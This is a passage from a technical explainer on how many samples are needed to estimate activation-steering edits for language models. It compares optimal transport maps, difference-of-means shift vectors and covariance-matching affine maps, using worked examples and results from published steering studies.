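| 2,047 | −0.5 | 4 |

The last row comes from setting 2a/(2a − 2 + d) equal to 1/2, which gives a = (d − 2)/2, or 2,047 at d = 4,096. So even a squared error of order n^(−1/2), which shrinks more slowly than the 1/n error of the fitted shift in one dimension, requires about 2,047 bounded derivatives. For Gemma-2-2B, with d = 2,304, it requires 1,151.

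Some maps are this smooth, such as an affine map, which has derivatives of every order, all of them zero after the first. But someone willing to assume 2,047 bounded derivatives might as well assume a specific form for the map and estimate its parameters.

### Why no estimator can do better

Hütter and Rigollet prove the lower bound by constructing many maps that differ meaningfully but produce samples that are hard to tell apart.

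We start with a source that is uniform on the cube and divide the cube into kᵈ cells of side 1/k. In each cell, we can add a small bump to the potential. The bump moves points within its cell by a distance of order k^(−a), about as far as the smoothness condition allows. Each pattern of bumps gives a different optimal map. A result from coding theory guarantees at least 2^(kᵈ/8) patterns, any two of which differ in at least an eighth of the cells. The squared distance between any two of the corresponding maps is therefore at least of order k^(−2a).

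All the maps have the same source, so an estimator can only tell them apart using the target sample. A bump changes the target's density by an amount of order k^(−(a−1)). One sample point carries information about the pattern of order k^(−2(a−1)), the square of that change, so n points carry about n·k^(−2(a−1)). Identifying one pattern among 2^(kᵈ/8) takes information of order kᵈ. If we choose k to be about n^(1/(2a−2+d)), the sample carries too little information to identify the pattern. Any estimator must then confuse some of the maps, and its squared error is at least of order k^(−2a), which is the minimax rate.

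As with distances, the number of cells is what puts the dimension in the exponent.

However, the proof does not give a minimum error at n = 32, because Hütter and Rigollet allow their constants to depend on everything except n, including d. Their bump is a product of d one-dimensional bumps, so in thousands of dimensions it is almost flat over most of its cell, and the constant in front of the rate may be extremely small. Their upper bound has a similar limitation, because it applies only when n exceeds an unspecified threshold that also depends on d.

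### Infinitely many dimensions

Although the formula n^(−2a/(2a−2+d)) suggests that estimation becomes hopeless as d grows without limit, *Minimax Rates of Estimation for Optimal Transport Map between Infinite-Dimensional Spaces* (Ponnoprat and Imaizumi, 2025) finds that this depends on what one assumes about the map.

They first consider twice-differentiable maps on a space where coordinate j is at most j^(−b), so later coordinates have smaller ranges. The minimax squared error from n samples then lies between (log n)^(−(2b+1)) and (log n)^(−(2b−2)), though the upper bound requires b > 1. Logarithmic rates like these are very slow. If the error falls as (log n)^(−2), a team with 1,000 samples needs about 17,500 to halve it, a million to halve it again, and 300 million to halve it a third time.

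The second class also limits how the map varies along each coordinate. Ponnoprat and Imaizumi break the map into waves of different frequencies and require the high-frequency parts to be small, with stricter limits for later coordinates. An index r summarises these limits and is smaller for smoother maps. The minimax squared error for this class is n^(−2/(2+r)), up to logarithmic factors, and the exponent does not depend on the dimension. Their upper bound holds for r up to 2/3, and at r = 2/3 the rate is n^(−3/4).

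They tested this by fitting a neural network to simulated data with 100 samples and between 10 and 1,000 dimensions. The relative error did not grow with the dimension. In 200 dimensions, the error fell slightly faster than the theory predicts as the number of samples rose from 50 to 1,000. However, they chose true maps from the favourable class. If 4,096 coordinates all matter equally and the map has the same smoothness k in each, then r = 4,096/k, and r = 2/3 requires k = 6,144. The good rate comes from later coordinates mattering progressively less, and nobody has shown that maps between language-model activations have this property.

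### The argument that steering cannot work

These rates suggest an argument that nobody can estimate a distribution-matching intervention from the samples that steering teams use:

1. Steering by matching distributions requires the full optimal transport map.
2. That map is as complicated as a general smooth map.
3. Activations fill all d dimensions.
4. A few hundred texts are far too few at the resulting rate.
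5. Therefore the fitted map is far from the true one.

Steering could use a map other than the optimal one, since many maps carry P onto Q. In the example with two texts per side, the crossed map reproduces the target exactly, even though its average squared error as an estimate of the optimal map is 4. But giving up optimality does not make the problem much easier. If a method could find some map that brought the source close to Q in W2, we could run the method on a source we already know, such as a uniform distribution, and get an accurate estimate of Q. The limits on estimating a distribution rule this out in the worst case.

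The scale-and-shift map that Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues fitted to Gemma-2-2B removed most of the toxic continuations, even though it is unlikely to be the full optimal map. This is strong evidence that steering can make text less toxic without the full map, by matching the distributions only partly.

Estimating the true map can take far fewer samples if it belongs to a narrower class than general smooth maps. Balakrishnan and colleagues give the example of a finite list of M candidate potentials that includes the true one. Choosing the candidate that best fits the samples gives a squared error of order √(log M / n). Going from a thousand candidates to a million raises this bound by only about 40%, and the dimension d affects it only through constants that describe how large and how curved the potentials are. Affine maps are another small class.

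The true map could also be more complicated than this premise assumes. For example, the target might have separate clusters, so that the optimal map has to split the source distribution between them. Estimation might then be even harder than the minimax rate for smooth maps suggests.

**Activations may not fill all d dimensions.** Hütter and Rigollet's class includes only sources with positive density throughout the cube. If activations lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions, d is the wrong number to use in the formula. With ten dimensions and a = 1, halving the squared error takes 32 times as many samples. Distances can be estimated at the low-dimensional rate even if only one of the two distributions is low-dimensional, and Balakrishnan and colleagues report a conjecture that the same holds for maps. Researchers have confirmed the conjecture in the extreme case of a known source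 and a target with finitely many points, where the squared error falls as n^(−1/2) in any dimension.

However, the worst-case rate can still be logarithmic when most coordinates are small, as in Ponnoprat and Imaizumi's first class, where the coordinates shrink steadily.

**Are a few hundred texts too few?** If the exponent really is −2/d with d in the thousands, no sample that anyone could collect would noticeably improve the estimate. But the rate does not give the size of the error at n = 32. The Gaussian example gives that error for the nearest-neighbour map on one distribution. The map is useless there, but this result does not apply to estimators that assume more about the map.

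**The first four premises do not imply that the fitted map is far from the true one.** A minimax lower bound guarantees that every estimator has a large error on at least one problem in the class, but that problem can be different for each estimator, so a given estimator need not do badly on Gemma's activations. For example, an estimator that always leaves activations unchanged has zero error when the two distributions are the same, however small the sample.

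In the hard problems that Hütter and Rigollet's proof uses, every map is the identity plus a pattern of separate local rearrangements. In the usual picture of steering, by contrast, unwanted and wanted text differ by a large movement that many activations share. Leaving every activation unchanged would already come within a constant factor of the proof's lower bound on error. The proof therefore shows that no estimator can reliably recover an arbitrary pattern of local rearrangements, but it does not rule out estimating a large shared movement from a small sample.

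## Matching only the means

The simplest shared movement is a constant shift by one vector v. Fitting it takes only two sample means, and the error of a sample mean shrinks at the same rate regardless of the dimension. A few hundred texts can therefore be enough to estimate a shift, though a shift can't do everything a richer map can.

### When a shift is the optimal map

Suppose the target distribution is the source distribution, whatever its shape, shifted by a vector v. Every transport map between them then moves points by v on average. The average squared length of the movements is at least the squared length of their average, so it is at least ‖v‖² for every map. Shifting every point by v achieves exactly ‖v‖², so the constant shift is optimal.

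Two Gaussian distributions with equal covariances differ only by a shift. Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* that difference-of-means steering implicitly assumes this case. Non-Gaussian distributions can differ by more than a shift even when their covariances are equal. For example, no shift turns a source with one peak into a target with two.

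When the shapes differ, the shift has an approximation error. The optimal map T moves activations by v on average, so the average squared distance between T(X) and X + v is W2² − ‖v‖². In the earlier example with two texts per side, this is 10 − 9 = 1, which matches the one unit by which the shifted points missed.

### The smallest edit that matches the means

Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, justify the shift without assuming anything about the shapes of the distributions. They consider affine maps s(x) = Wx + b that act on source activations and leave target activations alone. Among the maps that give the source the same mean as the target, the one that changes activations least, in average squared distance, has W equal to the identity and b equal to the target mean minus the source mean.

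They prove this with Lagrange multipliers, but there is a shorter way. If s moves the source mean by v, then

$$\mathbb{E}\|s(X)-X\|^2=\|v\|^2+\mathbb{E}\|s(X)-X-v\|^2 .$$

The constraint fixes the first term. The second is zero only if every activation moves by exactly v, so the shift minimizes the sum even among maps that are not affine. The shift is the only affine solution if the source covariance has full rank, meaning that activations vary in every direction. Activations from a sample of 32 texts do not vary in every direction, so many other affine maps match the sample means and reach the same minimum. These maps agree with the shift on the sampled activations but differ from it on new ones.

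Matching the means is a weaker constraint than it may sound. Earlier work by Belrose and colleagues on erasing concepts from activations showed that two groups have equal means exactly when no linear classifier can tell them apart better than a constant guess. A non-linear classifier might still separate them easily. The theorem identifies the smallest change that matches the means, but doesn't establish whether matching them is enough to change the model's text.

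Singh and colleagues tested that on GPT-2 large, an older and smaller model. They fitted the shift to last-token activations from labelled toxic and non-toxic comments, and applied it during generation whenever an activation was closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic mean. For each of 10,000 non-toxic prompts, they sampled 25 continuations and recorded the highest toxicity score. The shift lowered the average of these scores from 0.39 to 0.33, and matching covariances as well lowered it to 0.29. The shift also made the text slightly less fluent, raising its perplexity under a larger model from 24.7 to 28.0.

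In a second experiment, they measured gender bias in a classifier that predicts people's professions from a language model's activations on their biographies. Matching the means cut the gap in true positive rates between men and women by nearly half with GPT-2's activations, from 0.168 to 0.094, but barely reduced it with Llama-2-7B's, from 0.143 to 0.139.

### The sampling error of the vector

In practice we replace the true means with sample means and use v̂ = ȳ − x̄, where ȳ is the average of n target activations and x̄ is the average of n source activations. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) considers an ideal case in which every target activation equals its paired source activation plus the same vector. The difference of means then recovers that vector exactly, while other common methods often fail to. For example, one method takes the direction in which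 the paired differences vary most, and it fails here because the differences are all identical.

Real activations do vary. The source mean x̄ misses the true mean by the average of n independent deviations. Squaring that average gives one squared term per text, plus cross terms between different texts. The cross terms average to zero, which leaves tr(Σ_P)/n. The trace, tr(Σ_P), is the sum of the variances of all the coordinates, or equivalently the average squared distance of a source activation from the source mean. The target side works the same way, and the two errors are independent, so

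$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat v-v\|^2=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_P)+\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_Q)}{n}.$$

*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves a one-sided version, in which the concept examples are fixed and only the comparison texts are random. The total variance is then a single trace divided by the number of comparison texts.

The formula is exact at every sample size and for any distribution with finite variances. Doubling n halves the squared error, whether in ten dimensions or 4,096. The dimension affects the error only through the traces, which sum the variances of all the coordinates.

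That noise can still be large. In the running Gaussian example, with 4,096 coordinates of variance 1 and a true shift of length 10, each covariance trace is 4,096. With 32 texts per side, the expected squared error of v̂ is 8,192/32 = 256, which corresponds to an error of length about 16. Leaving the activations unchanged gives a squared error of 100, so the fitted shift is worse than no edit until there are about 82 texts per side. With 1,024 texts per side, the fitted shift's expected squared error falls to 8, while the nearest-neighbour map's is still above 8,100.

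### How far the direction is off

Teams that use steering usually tune the strength of the edit separately, so the direction of v̂ often matters more than its length. The cosine of the angle between v̂ and v measures how well the directions agree. It is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular.

If the sampling error is spread over many directions, almost all of it is perpendicular to v. The true vector and the error then form the two short sides of a right triangle, with v̂ as the long side. This gives

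$$\cos(\hat v,v)\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r/n}},\qquad r=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_P)+\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_Q)}{\|v\|^2}.$$

The ratio r is the noise in a single text per side divided by the squared length of the true difference. In the Gaussian example, r is about 82, and the cosine with 32 texts is only 0.53. The formula is less reliable if the noise lies mostly in a few directions, because the cosine can then vary a lot between samples.

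| r | Texts per side for cosine 0.90 | For 0.95 | For 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 28 | 148 |
| 15 | 64 | 139 | 739 |
| 82 (Gaussian example) | 350 | 759 | 4,035 |

A team can estimate r from its own fitting sample. The squared length of v̂ averages ‖v‖² plus the total sampling variance, or 100 + 256 = 356 in the Gaussian example. The sample variances give a good estimate of the 256, and subtracting it leaves an estimate of ‖v‖² with a standard deviation of about 7.5. The estimated length will usually fall between 9.6 and 10.4, even though the estimate of the direction is poor. This works because the squared errors in the 4,096 coordinates add up to a predictable total, even though the error in each coordinate is unknown.

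Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, used the reciprocal of r as a signal-to-noise ratio. They computed it for 38 datasets and many layers of six models, and compared it with steerability, the rate at which a model's preference for the wanted answer grows with the strength of the edit. The correlation was 0.76. They also simulated activations with a known true direction, using 400 pairs of examples and between 512 and 5,120 dimensions. In these simulations, the rank correlation between the ratio and the cosine with the true direction was 0.91. The formula predicts a high value, since r alone determines the cosine when n is fixed. The result for real models is harder to interpret because, as Bhattarai and Alhanai acknowledge, something else could make a behaviour both easy to separate and easy to steer.

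### How quickly real vectors settle

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how many examples are needed to estimate a stable steering vector. He used Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 datasets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Each example pairs one question with two answers, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. He recorded the layer 13 activations at the answer token for both answers, then averaged the differences across examples to get the vector.

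For each dataset, Braun computed a reference vector from 500 pairs. He drew 25 random subsets of these pairs at each size (15, 30 and so on up to 150) and computed the cosine between each subset's vector and the reference. Most datasets had an average cosine above 0.9 at 100 pairs and above 0.95 at 150. Braun concluded that about 150 pairs are enough for most datasets.

These cosines flatter the estimate, because every subset comes from the reference set. A 150-pair subset makes up 30% of the reference, so the two vectors share some of their sampling error. We can correct for this. For paired data, r is the trace of the covariance of the paired differences divided by ‖v‖². The squared length of a vector from m pairs is about ‖v‖²(1 + r/m), and subset vectors scatter around the reference in the same way that the reference scatters around the truth. The measured cosine is therefore about

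$$\sqrt{\frac{1+r/500}{1+r/m}} .$$

Setting this to 0.95 with m = 150 gives r ≈ 24, so the cosine with the true vector is 1/√(1 + 24/150), or about 0.93. Similarly, a measured 0.9 at 100 pairs corresponds to a true cosine of about 0.87. The correction is small, and 150 pairs still look adequate for most of these datasets. With r = 24, however, 32 pairs would give a cosine of only about 0.75.

Another of Braun's measurements supports this range for r. In the most steerable datasets, a typical paired difference was about twice as long as the steering vector, and in the least steerable it was more than four times as long. The squared length of a paired difference averages ‖v‖²(1 + r), so r ranges from roughly 3 to over 15. At r ≈ 3, the most steerable behaviours would reach a cosine of 0.95 with about 28 pairs.

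The numbers may not apply to unpaired data such as toxic and non-toxic comments. When both halves of a pair share a question, much of the variation between questions cancels in the difference. If the two halves have equal variances and a correlation of 0.8 in every coordinate, r is a fifth of what it would be for unrelated texts, and a team without pairs would need five times as many texts to reach the same cosine.

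The wording of the examples also matters. Braun tried adding an instruction that encourages or discourages the behaviour, and recording activations before the model answers. With these prompts, ten pairs gave a cosine similarity with the reference above 0.95 for most datasets.

### More examples allow stronger edits

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, looked at how sample size affects a steered model's text. They steered Llama-3.1-8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, writing styles and personas, by adding a multiple c of the difference-of-means vector at layer 15. Another language model scored how strongly each answer showed the behaviour. The score generally rose until c reached a low or moderate value and then fell, while the answers became steadily less coherent and relevant.

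Bas and Novak then varied the number of examples used to compute the vector and tried values of c from 1 to 10. Vectors computed from small samples did best at low values of c. With larger samples, performance kept improving as c increased, and quality collapsed only at higher values. They illustrate this with one persona, a vegan, so the size of the effect may differ for other behaviours.

The sampling formula offers an explanation. Adding c·v̂ moves an activation by about c‖v‖ in the true direction, however many examples went into v̂. It also pushes the activation sideways, in an arbitrary direction, by about c‖v‖√(r/n). If the sideways push is what damages the text, four times as many examples would allow an edit twice as strong for the same damage. (A very strong edit along the true direction can do damage too, so the gain can't continue forever.)

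Bas and Novak also noticed that the raw difference between the two sets of activations shrank as the sample grew, while steering improved. This fits the formula, because noise from a small sample makes v̂ longer. In the Gaussian example, v̂ is typically 18.9 long with 32 texts per side and 10.4 with 1,024, so a long vector can be a sign of too few texts. Across the 50 behaviours, the size of the difference had almost no correlation with steering success (−0.045). Length alone gives little information about the direction, but the ratio that Bhattarai and Alhanai used accounts for the noise.

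### A stable vector can be the wrong one

A vector that hardly changes when we add more examples has a small sampling error. It may still be a poor intervention, because the two sets of examples can differ in ways unrelated to the behaviour. If most of the toxic comments are about politics and most of the non-toxic ones are about cooking, the difference of means includes a shift from politics to cooking. With more comments from the same sources, we would only estimate that unwanted shift more precisely.

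Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* with ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark. They built two training sets of equal size, one with a natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of examples from a single topic group. Their vector was the target concept's mean minus the average of all the concepts' means. With the skewed set, this vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, so its cosine with any direction perpendicular to the topic could be at most 0.53. The benchmark score, which combines concept expression, instruction-following and fluency on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the topic direction from the vector brought the score back to 0.583, which is strong evidence that the skew caused the loss.

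Braun's convergence test could not detect this kind of problem, since the subsets and the reference would share the same skew.

Bad examples cause a similar bias. If 5% of the texts have activations far from where they should be, the sample mean moves by 5% of their average displacement, however large the sample is. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) replaces the ordinary mean with robust estimators, which limit the influence of outliers, and finds that a method by Lee and Valiant is the most consistently effective.

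Even with clean data, the vector depends on the type of prompt used to elicit the behaviour. Braun fitted vectors for the same behaviours with seven types of prompt, using 250 pairs each, and found that cosines between vectors from different types ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Some of these vectors are almost perpendicular, yet on average every type moved the model towards the wanted answers, and no type was clearly best. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that, for five traits in two models, vectors with clearly different directions had the same effect on behaviour. The fact that a vector works is therefore weak evidence that its direction represents the concept, and a low cosine with the true difference of means does not prove that a vector will fail.

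Finally, even with perfect examples, a constant shift may be the wrong kind of map. Suppose the target's coordinates in the Gaussian example have a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 1. Shifting by the exact difference of means then leaves a squared error of 4,096 × 0.1², or about 41. Making no edit leaves about 141, because it corrects neither the means nor the spread. When the shift is estimated, sampling error is the larger source of error up to about 221 texts per side. Beyond that, most of the error comes from the difference in spread, which no constant shift can correct.

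## Matching means and covariances

A constant shift changes only the mean of the activations, so their covariance matrix stays the same. This matrix has the variance of each coordinate on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of coordinates elsewhere. An affine map can match both the mean and the covariance of the target, but estimating it takes far more texts than estimating a shift.

### The map between two Gaussians

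In one dimension, as *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) shows, the optimal map between Gaussians subtracts the source mean, multiplies by the ratio of the target's standard deviation to the source's, and adds the target mean. With means m₁ and m₂ and covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂, the general version is

$$T(x)=m_2+A(x-m_1),\qquad A=\Sigma_1^{-1/2}\left(\Sigma_1^{1/2}\,\Sigma_2\,\Sigma_1^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\Sigma_1^{-1/2}.$$

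Here Σ^(1/2) is the symmetric matrix with non-negative eigenvalues whose square is Σ, and it plays the role of the standard deviation.

The factors of A act from right to left. Multiplying by Σ₁^(−1/2) "whitens" the centred activation, making its coordinates uncorrelated with variance 1. The middle factor then gives the result the covariance Σ₁^(1/2) Σ₂ Σ₁^(1/2), which is the target covariance with an extra Σ₁^(1/2) on each side. The last factor cancels both extra terms and leaves Σ₂.

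Whitening and then multiplying by Σ₂^(1/2) is simpler and also produces the covariance Σ₂. But the combined matrix Σ₂^(1/2) Σ₁^(−1/2) is usually not symmetric, so by Brenier's theorem it can't be the optimal map, and in effect it includes an unnecessary rotation.

For example, take a source with mean (0, 0), a target with mean (3, 1), and covariances

$$\Sigma_1=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma_2=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\6&8\end{pmatrix}.$$

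The source's coordinates are uncorrelated, while the target's have a correlation of about 0.95. The middle factor and the result are

$$\begin{pmatrix}20&12\\12&8\end{pmatrix}^{1/2}=\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad A=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The map sends the activation (2, 1) to (3, 4) + (3, 1) = (6, 5). The average squared distance it moves activations is 16, with 10 due to the difference in means and 6 to the difference in covariances. Whitening and then multiplying by Σ₂^(1/2) gives the same mean and covariance, but the average squared distance is about 16.4.

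### Beyond Gaussian data

*Concentration bounds for linear Monge mapping estimation and optimal transport domain adaptation* (Flamary, Lounici and Ferrari, 2020) shows that the formula can also be exact for other distributions. If an affine map whose matrix is symmetric with positive eigenvalues transforms the source into the target, that map is the optimal one and the formula recovers it. The source can have any shape, as long as its variances are finite.

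The symmetry condition matters when, for example, the source is uniform over a square and the target is uniform over the same square rotated by 45 degrees. The two distributions have the same mean and the same covariance, which is a multiple of the identity. A is therefore the identity, and the map leaves every point where it was, even though the distributions differ at the corners.

Singh and colleagues justify the formula without assuming the distributions have a particular shape. If both covariances have full rank, the formula gives the affine map that matches the target's mean and covariance while changing the source activations least, measured by average squared distance. They named the resulting steering method MiMiC.

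### What covariance matching adds in practice

In their experiment on predicting professions from biographies, matching covariances reduced gender bias much more reliably than the shift did. The table shows the gap in true positive rates between men and women.

| Model | No edit | Means matched | Means and covariances matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.155 | 0.141 | 0.093 |
| GPT-2 | 0.168 | 0.094 | 0.070 |
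| Llama-2-7B | 0.143 | 0.139 | 0.085 |

The largest drop in accuracy was small, from 67.6% to 66.0% for GPT-2. Matching covariances also broke up clusters that the shift had left in place. After the edit, about 52% of each biography's 128 nearest neighbours shared its gender label, the proportion expected by chance in this dataset.

For Llama-2-7B, Singh and colleagues first reduced the activations from 4,096 coordinates to 768, which cut the number of free entries in each covariance matrix from about 8.4 million to 295,296. Their result therefore does not show that a covariance can be estimated well in the full space.

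A second experiment classified the sentiment of tweets in two dialects of American English, using ten versions of the dataset with different amounts of bias. Here the extra matching didn't help. Both methods greatly reduced the bias in the more skewed versions, and the shift alone left the smaller gap between dialects in seven of the ten.

For toxicity, the advantage of covariance matching depends on how many activations one edits. The scores reported earlier, 0.33 for the shift and 0.29 with covariances also matched, came from editing only activations closer to the toxic mean. When Singh and colleagues edited every activation, the shift reached 0.28 and covariance matching reached 0.17. But covariance matching then badly damaged the model's ability to predict Wikipedia text, raising its perplexity from 22.6 to 54.0, while the shift raised it only to 23.7. Shifting every activation therefore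 removed about as much toxicity as selective covariance matching, with slightly less damage on Wikipedia text.

### How many samples the theorem requires

In practice we replace the means and covariances in the formula with their sample versions. Flamary and colleagues bound the resulting error under these conditions:

- Both distributions are sub-Gaussian, meaning that extreme values are about as rare as under a Gaussian.
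- Every eigenvalue of Σ₁ and Σ₂ lies between two fixed positive constants, c and C. An eigenvalue of a covariance matrix is the variance along one of its principal directions.
- The source sample size n₁ is at least d, and the target sample size n₂ is at least a large constant times the effective rank of Σ₂.

The effective rank r(Σ) is the trace of Σ divided by its largest eigenvalue. It equals d if all directions have the same variance and is close to 1 if a single direction has nearly all of it. For any t > 0, with probability at least 1 − e^(−t) − 1/n₁ over the fitting samples, the fitted map T̂ satisfies

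$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat T(X)-T(X)\|\;\le\;K\sqrt{r(\Sigma_1)}\;\max\left\{\sqrt{\tfrac{r(\Sigma_1)}{n_1}},\ \sqrt{\tfrac{r(\Sigma_2)}{n_2}},\ \sqrt{\tfrac{t}{n}},\ \tfrac{t}{n}\right\},$$

where X is a new source activation, n is the smaller of n₁ and n₂, and K does not depend on the sample sizes, the effective ranks or d.

Flamary and colleagues call this rate "dimension-free", which is accurate for the exponent because the error falls as n^(−1/2) whatever the dimension. But the number of texts needed to reach a given accuracy still depends on the dimension through the effective rank. The theorem requires every eigenvalue to be between c and C, so the trace is at least cd and the largest eigenvalue is at most C. The effective rank is therefore at least (c/C)d, which grows in proportion to d.

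With n texts per side, the bound is then of order d/√n. The distance from a typical activation to the mean is of order √d, so the error relative to that distance is of order √(d/n). Keeping the relative error constant requires n to grow in proportion to d.

A calculation for standard Gaussian activations gives the same scaling. When n is much larger than d, the fitted matrix Â is approximately the identity plus half the difference between the errors in the two sample covariances. Adding the error in the means gives

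$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat T(X)-T(X)\|^2\approx\frac{d(d+1)}{2n}+\frac{2d}{n}.$$

The first term is the error from estimating the covariances, and the second is the error of the fitted shift. Keeping their total below 5% of the activations' variance takes a little over ten texts per dimension on each side, which is more than 1,000 texts per side in 100 dimensions and more than 40,000 in 4,096.

Even 40,000 texts may not be enough if the change we want to make is small. In the running Gaussian example, the fitted shift does better than no edit from about 82 texts per side. The fitted affine map needs more than 80,000 per side to do so, because it also estimates 8.4 million covariance entries per side that make no difference here. For a change of fixed length, the n that the affine map needs grows as d².

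These sample requirements still grow far more slowly with dimension than the exponential requirement for estimating a map of unknown form. With the affine map, doubling the dimension doubles the number of texts needed for a fixed relative error. With a general map, squared error falls as n^(−2/d), so doubling the dimension squares the factor by which n must grow to halve the error. Forty thousand labelled texts are expensive, but a large team could collect them.

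Balakrishnan and colleagues are more optimistic and conclude from the theorem that the fitted map can be useful when d is comparable to n. This is plausible if the effective rank is much smaller than d, but then some directions must have far more variance than others, so c/C must be small. This makes the constant K large, because the proof multiplies the error by the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest.

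The proof also uses a stronger condition than n₁ ≥ d. One step requires n₁ to exceed a large constant times the effective rank of Σ₁ times the square of that eigenvalue ratio. Exactly d source texts aren't even enough to compute the map, since subtracting the sample mean leaves a covariance matrix of rank d − 1, which has no inverse.

Flamary and colleagues' experiments show how poor the estimated map is with too few samples. They took 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, applied a motion blur to half of them, and estimated the blur as a map between the two unpaired sets. The general affine map did badly with fewer than 784 images per set and reached the expected convergence rate at about 1,000. A version restricted to convolutions, which apply the same local filter everywhere in the image, reached its expected rate with just over ten images. That restriction suits a blur, but the coordinates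 of a language model's activations have no comparable spatial layout.

### Thirty-two texts in 4,096 dimensions

Since 32 activations vary in at most 31 directions around their mean, their sample covariance has an estimated variance of exactly zero in at least 4,065 directions. In the Gaussian example, every direction has a true variance of 1. The estimated total variance is nearly right, but it is split among 31 directions, with about 128 in each and zero in all the others.

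The formula for A requires Σ₁^(−1/2), which does not exist if any eigenvalue is zero. A common workaround is the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the non-zero eigenvalues and keeps the zeros as zeros. The fitted map then discards the part of a new activation outside the 31 sampled directions, which is almost all of its variation. The map's squared error in the example is about 4,200, compared with 100 for no edit and 256 for the fitted shift.

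*Gaussian Optimal Transport Beyond Brenier's Theorem* (2025) studies pairs of Gaussians whose covariances have zero eigenvalues, and proves that an optimal map always exists from at least one of the two to the other. This does not solve the problem of small samples. If the zeros arise because the sample is small, the map matches only the sample covariances, while the true distributions vary in thousands of other directions.

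### Why small eigenvalues are dangerous

Collecting just over d texts makes the sample covariance invertible, but the fitted map can still be very inaccurate. Suppose the source and target distributions both have a true variance of 1 in every direction of a 4,096-dimensional space. We know the target covariance exactly and estimate the source covariance from 5,000 texts. The eigenvalues of the sample covariance then range from about 0.009 to 3.6.

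Whitening divides the activations along each direction by their estimated standard deviation. Where the estimated variance is 0.009, the map stretches activations by a factor of 1/√0.009, or about 10.5, although the correct factor is 1. Overestimating a variance does less harm, since an estimate of 3.6 shrinks activations by a factor of about 1.9. Averaged over all directions, the edited activations have about 5.5 times the correct variance.

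With a real model, this would mean large random changes in directions unrelated to toxicity. The fitted map would look perfect on the sample used to fit it, because it gives those 5,000 activations exactly the target covariance.

### Shrinkage

Chalvidal, Coeurdoux and Vanden-Eijnden (2026), in *Covariance Shrinkage via Stochastic Interpolation*, describe the standard remedy, which Ledoit and Wolf developed. Shrinkage replaces the sample covariance Σ̂ with a weighted average,

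$$\tilde\Sigma=(1-\alpha)\hat\Sigma+\alpha\tau I,$$

where I is the identity matrix, τ is the average variance per coordinate, and α is between 0 and 1. This raises the small eigenvalues and lowers the large ones. It reduces variance, meaning the amount by which the estimate changes from sample to sample, but adds bias, because it makes the directions look more alike than they are.

With τ = 1 and α = 0.5, the spurious eigenvalue of 0.009 becomes about 0.505, so the stretch falls from 10.5 to 1.4. In a direction where the true variance is 1.5 in the source and 0.5 in the target, the correct map multiplies by √(0.5/1.5), or about 0.58. Shrinking both covariances changes these variances to 1.25 and 0.75, and the factor becomes about 0.77. Shrinkage therefore removes most of the spurious stretch, but the map now corrects only about half of the real difference in spread.

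The best α depends on the sample size. Suppose half of 4,096 Gaussian coordinates have variance 0.5 and the other half have variance 1.5. Setting α = 1 gives the identity matrix, whose squared error summed over all entries is 1,024. The table compares this error with those of the sample covariance and the best weighted average.

| Texts | Squared error of sample covariance | Best α | Squared error after shrinkage |
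|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 524,448 | 0.998 | 1,022 |
| 1,024 | 16,389 | 0.94 | 964 |
| 16,384 | 1,024 | 0.50 | 512 |

With 32 texts, shrinkage lowers the error by a factor of more than 500, but it does so by ignoring the sample covariance almost entirely. The result is barely better than assuming that all coordinates have equal variance. If we shrink both covariances this much, A becomes nearly a multiple of the identity, and the affine map turns into a constant shift with one overall scaling. (The α that is best for estimating a covariance may not be best for the map, but the map has even more reason to avoid small eigenvalues.)

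Ordinary shrinkage also doesn't correct errors in the principal directions because, as Chalvidal and colleagues point out, the shrunken matrix has the same eigenvectors as the sample covariance. They propose a neural network that can adjust the directions as well. On brain-scan data with twice as many dimensions as samples, the network gave better predictions on held-out data than Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage.

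### A regularised map that works with 100 prompts

Even so, a heavily regularised Gaussian map can beat a shift when n is far below d. In *SAKE*, Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues (2025) used one to correct individual facts in a language model, such as the name of a country's president. For each fact, they generated about 100 paraphrases of a prompt and recorded the model's last-layer activations. They obtained target activations by adding instructions that made the model give the new answer. They fitted the affine map with a regularisation constant of 0.5 for Llama-2-7B, whose activations have 4,096 coordinates, and 0.01 for the smaller GPT2-XL.

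On Llama-2-7B, the constant shift produced the new answer for 91.1% of the original prompts but only 40.7% of test paraphrases. The affine map raised these figures to 97.7% and 82.0%. In a separate test of sample size, 50 paraphrases were enough to reach 92% on the original prompts and 84% on the test paraphrases.

The regularisation helps explain how so few prompts can suffice. The software adds the constant to the diagonal of both covariance matrices. In the thousands of directions where neither sample varies, both matrices then have the same variance, so A leaves those directions unchanged and the map only shifts them. The map rescales and mixes only the directions that appear in the samples, which is a much smaller task than estimating the full covariance.

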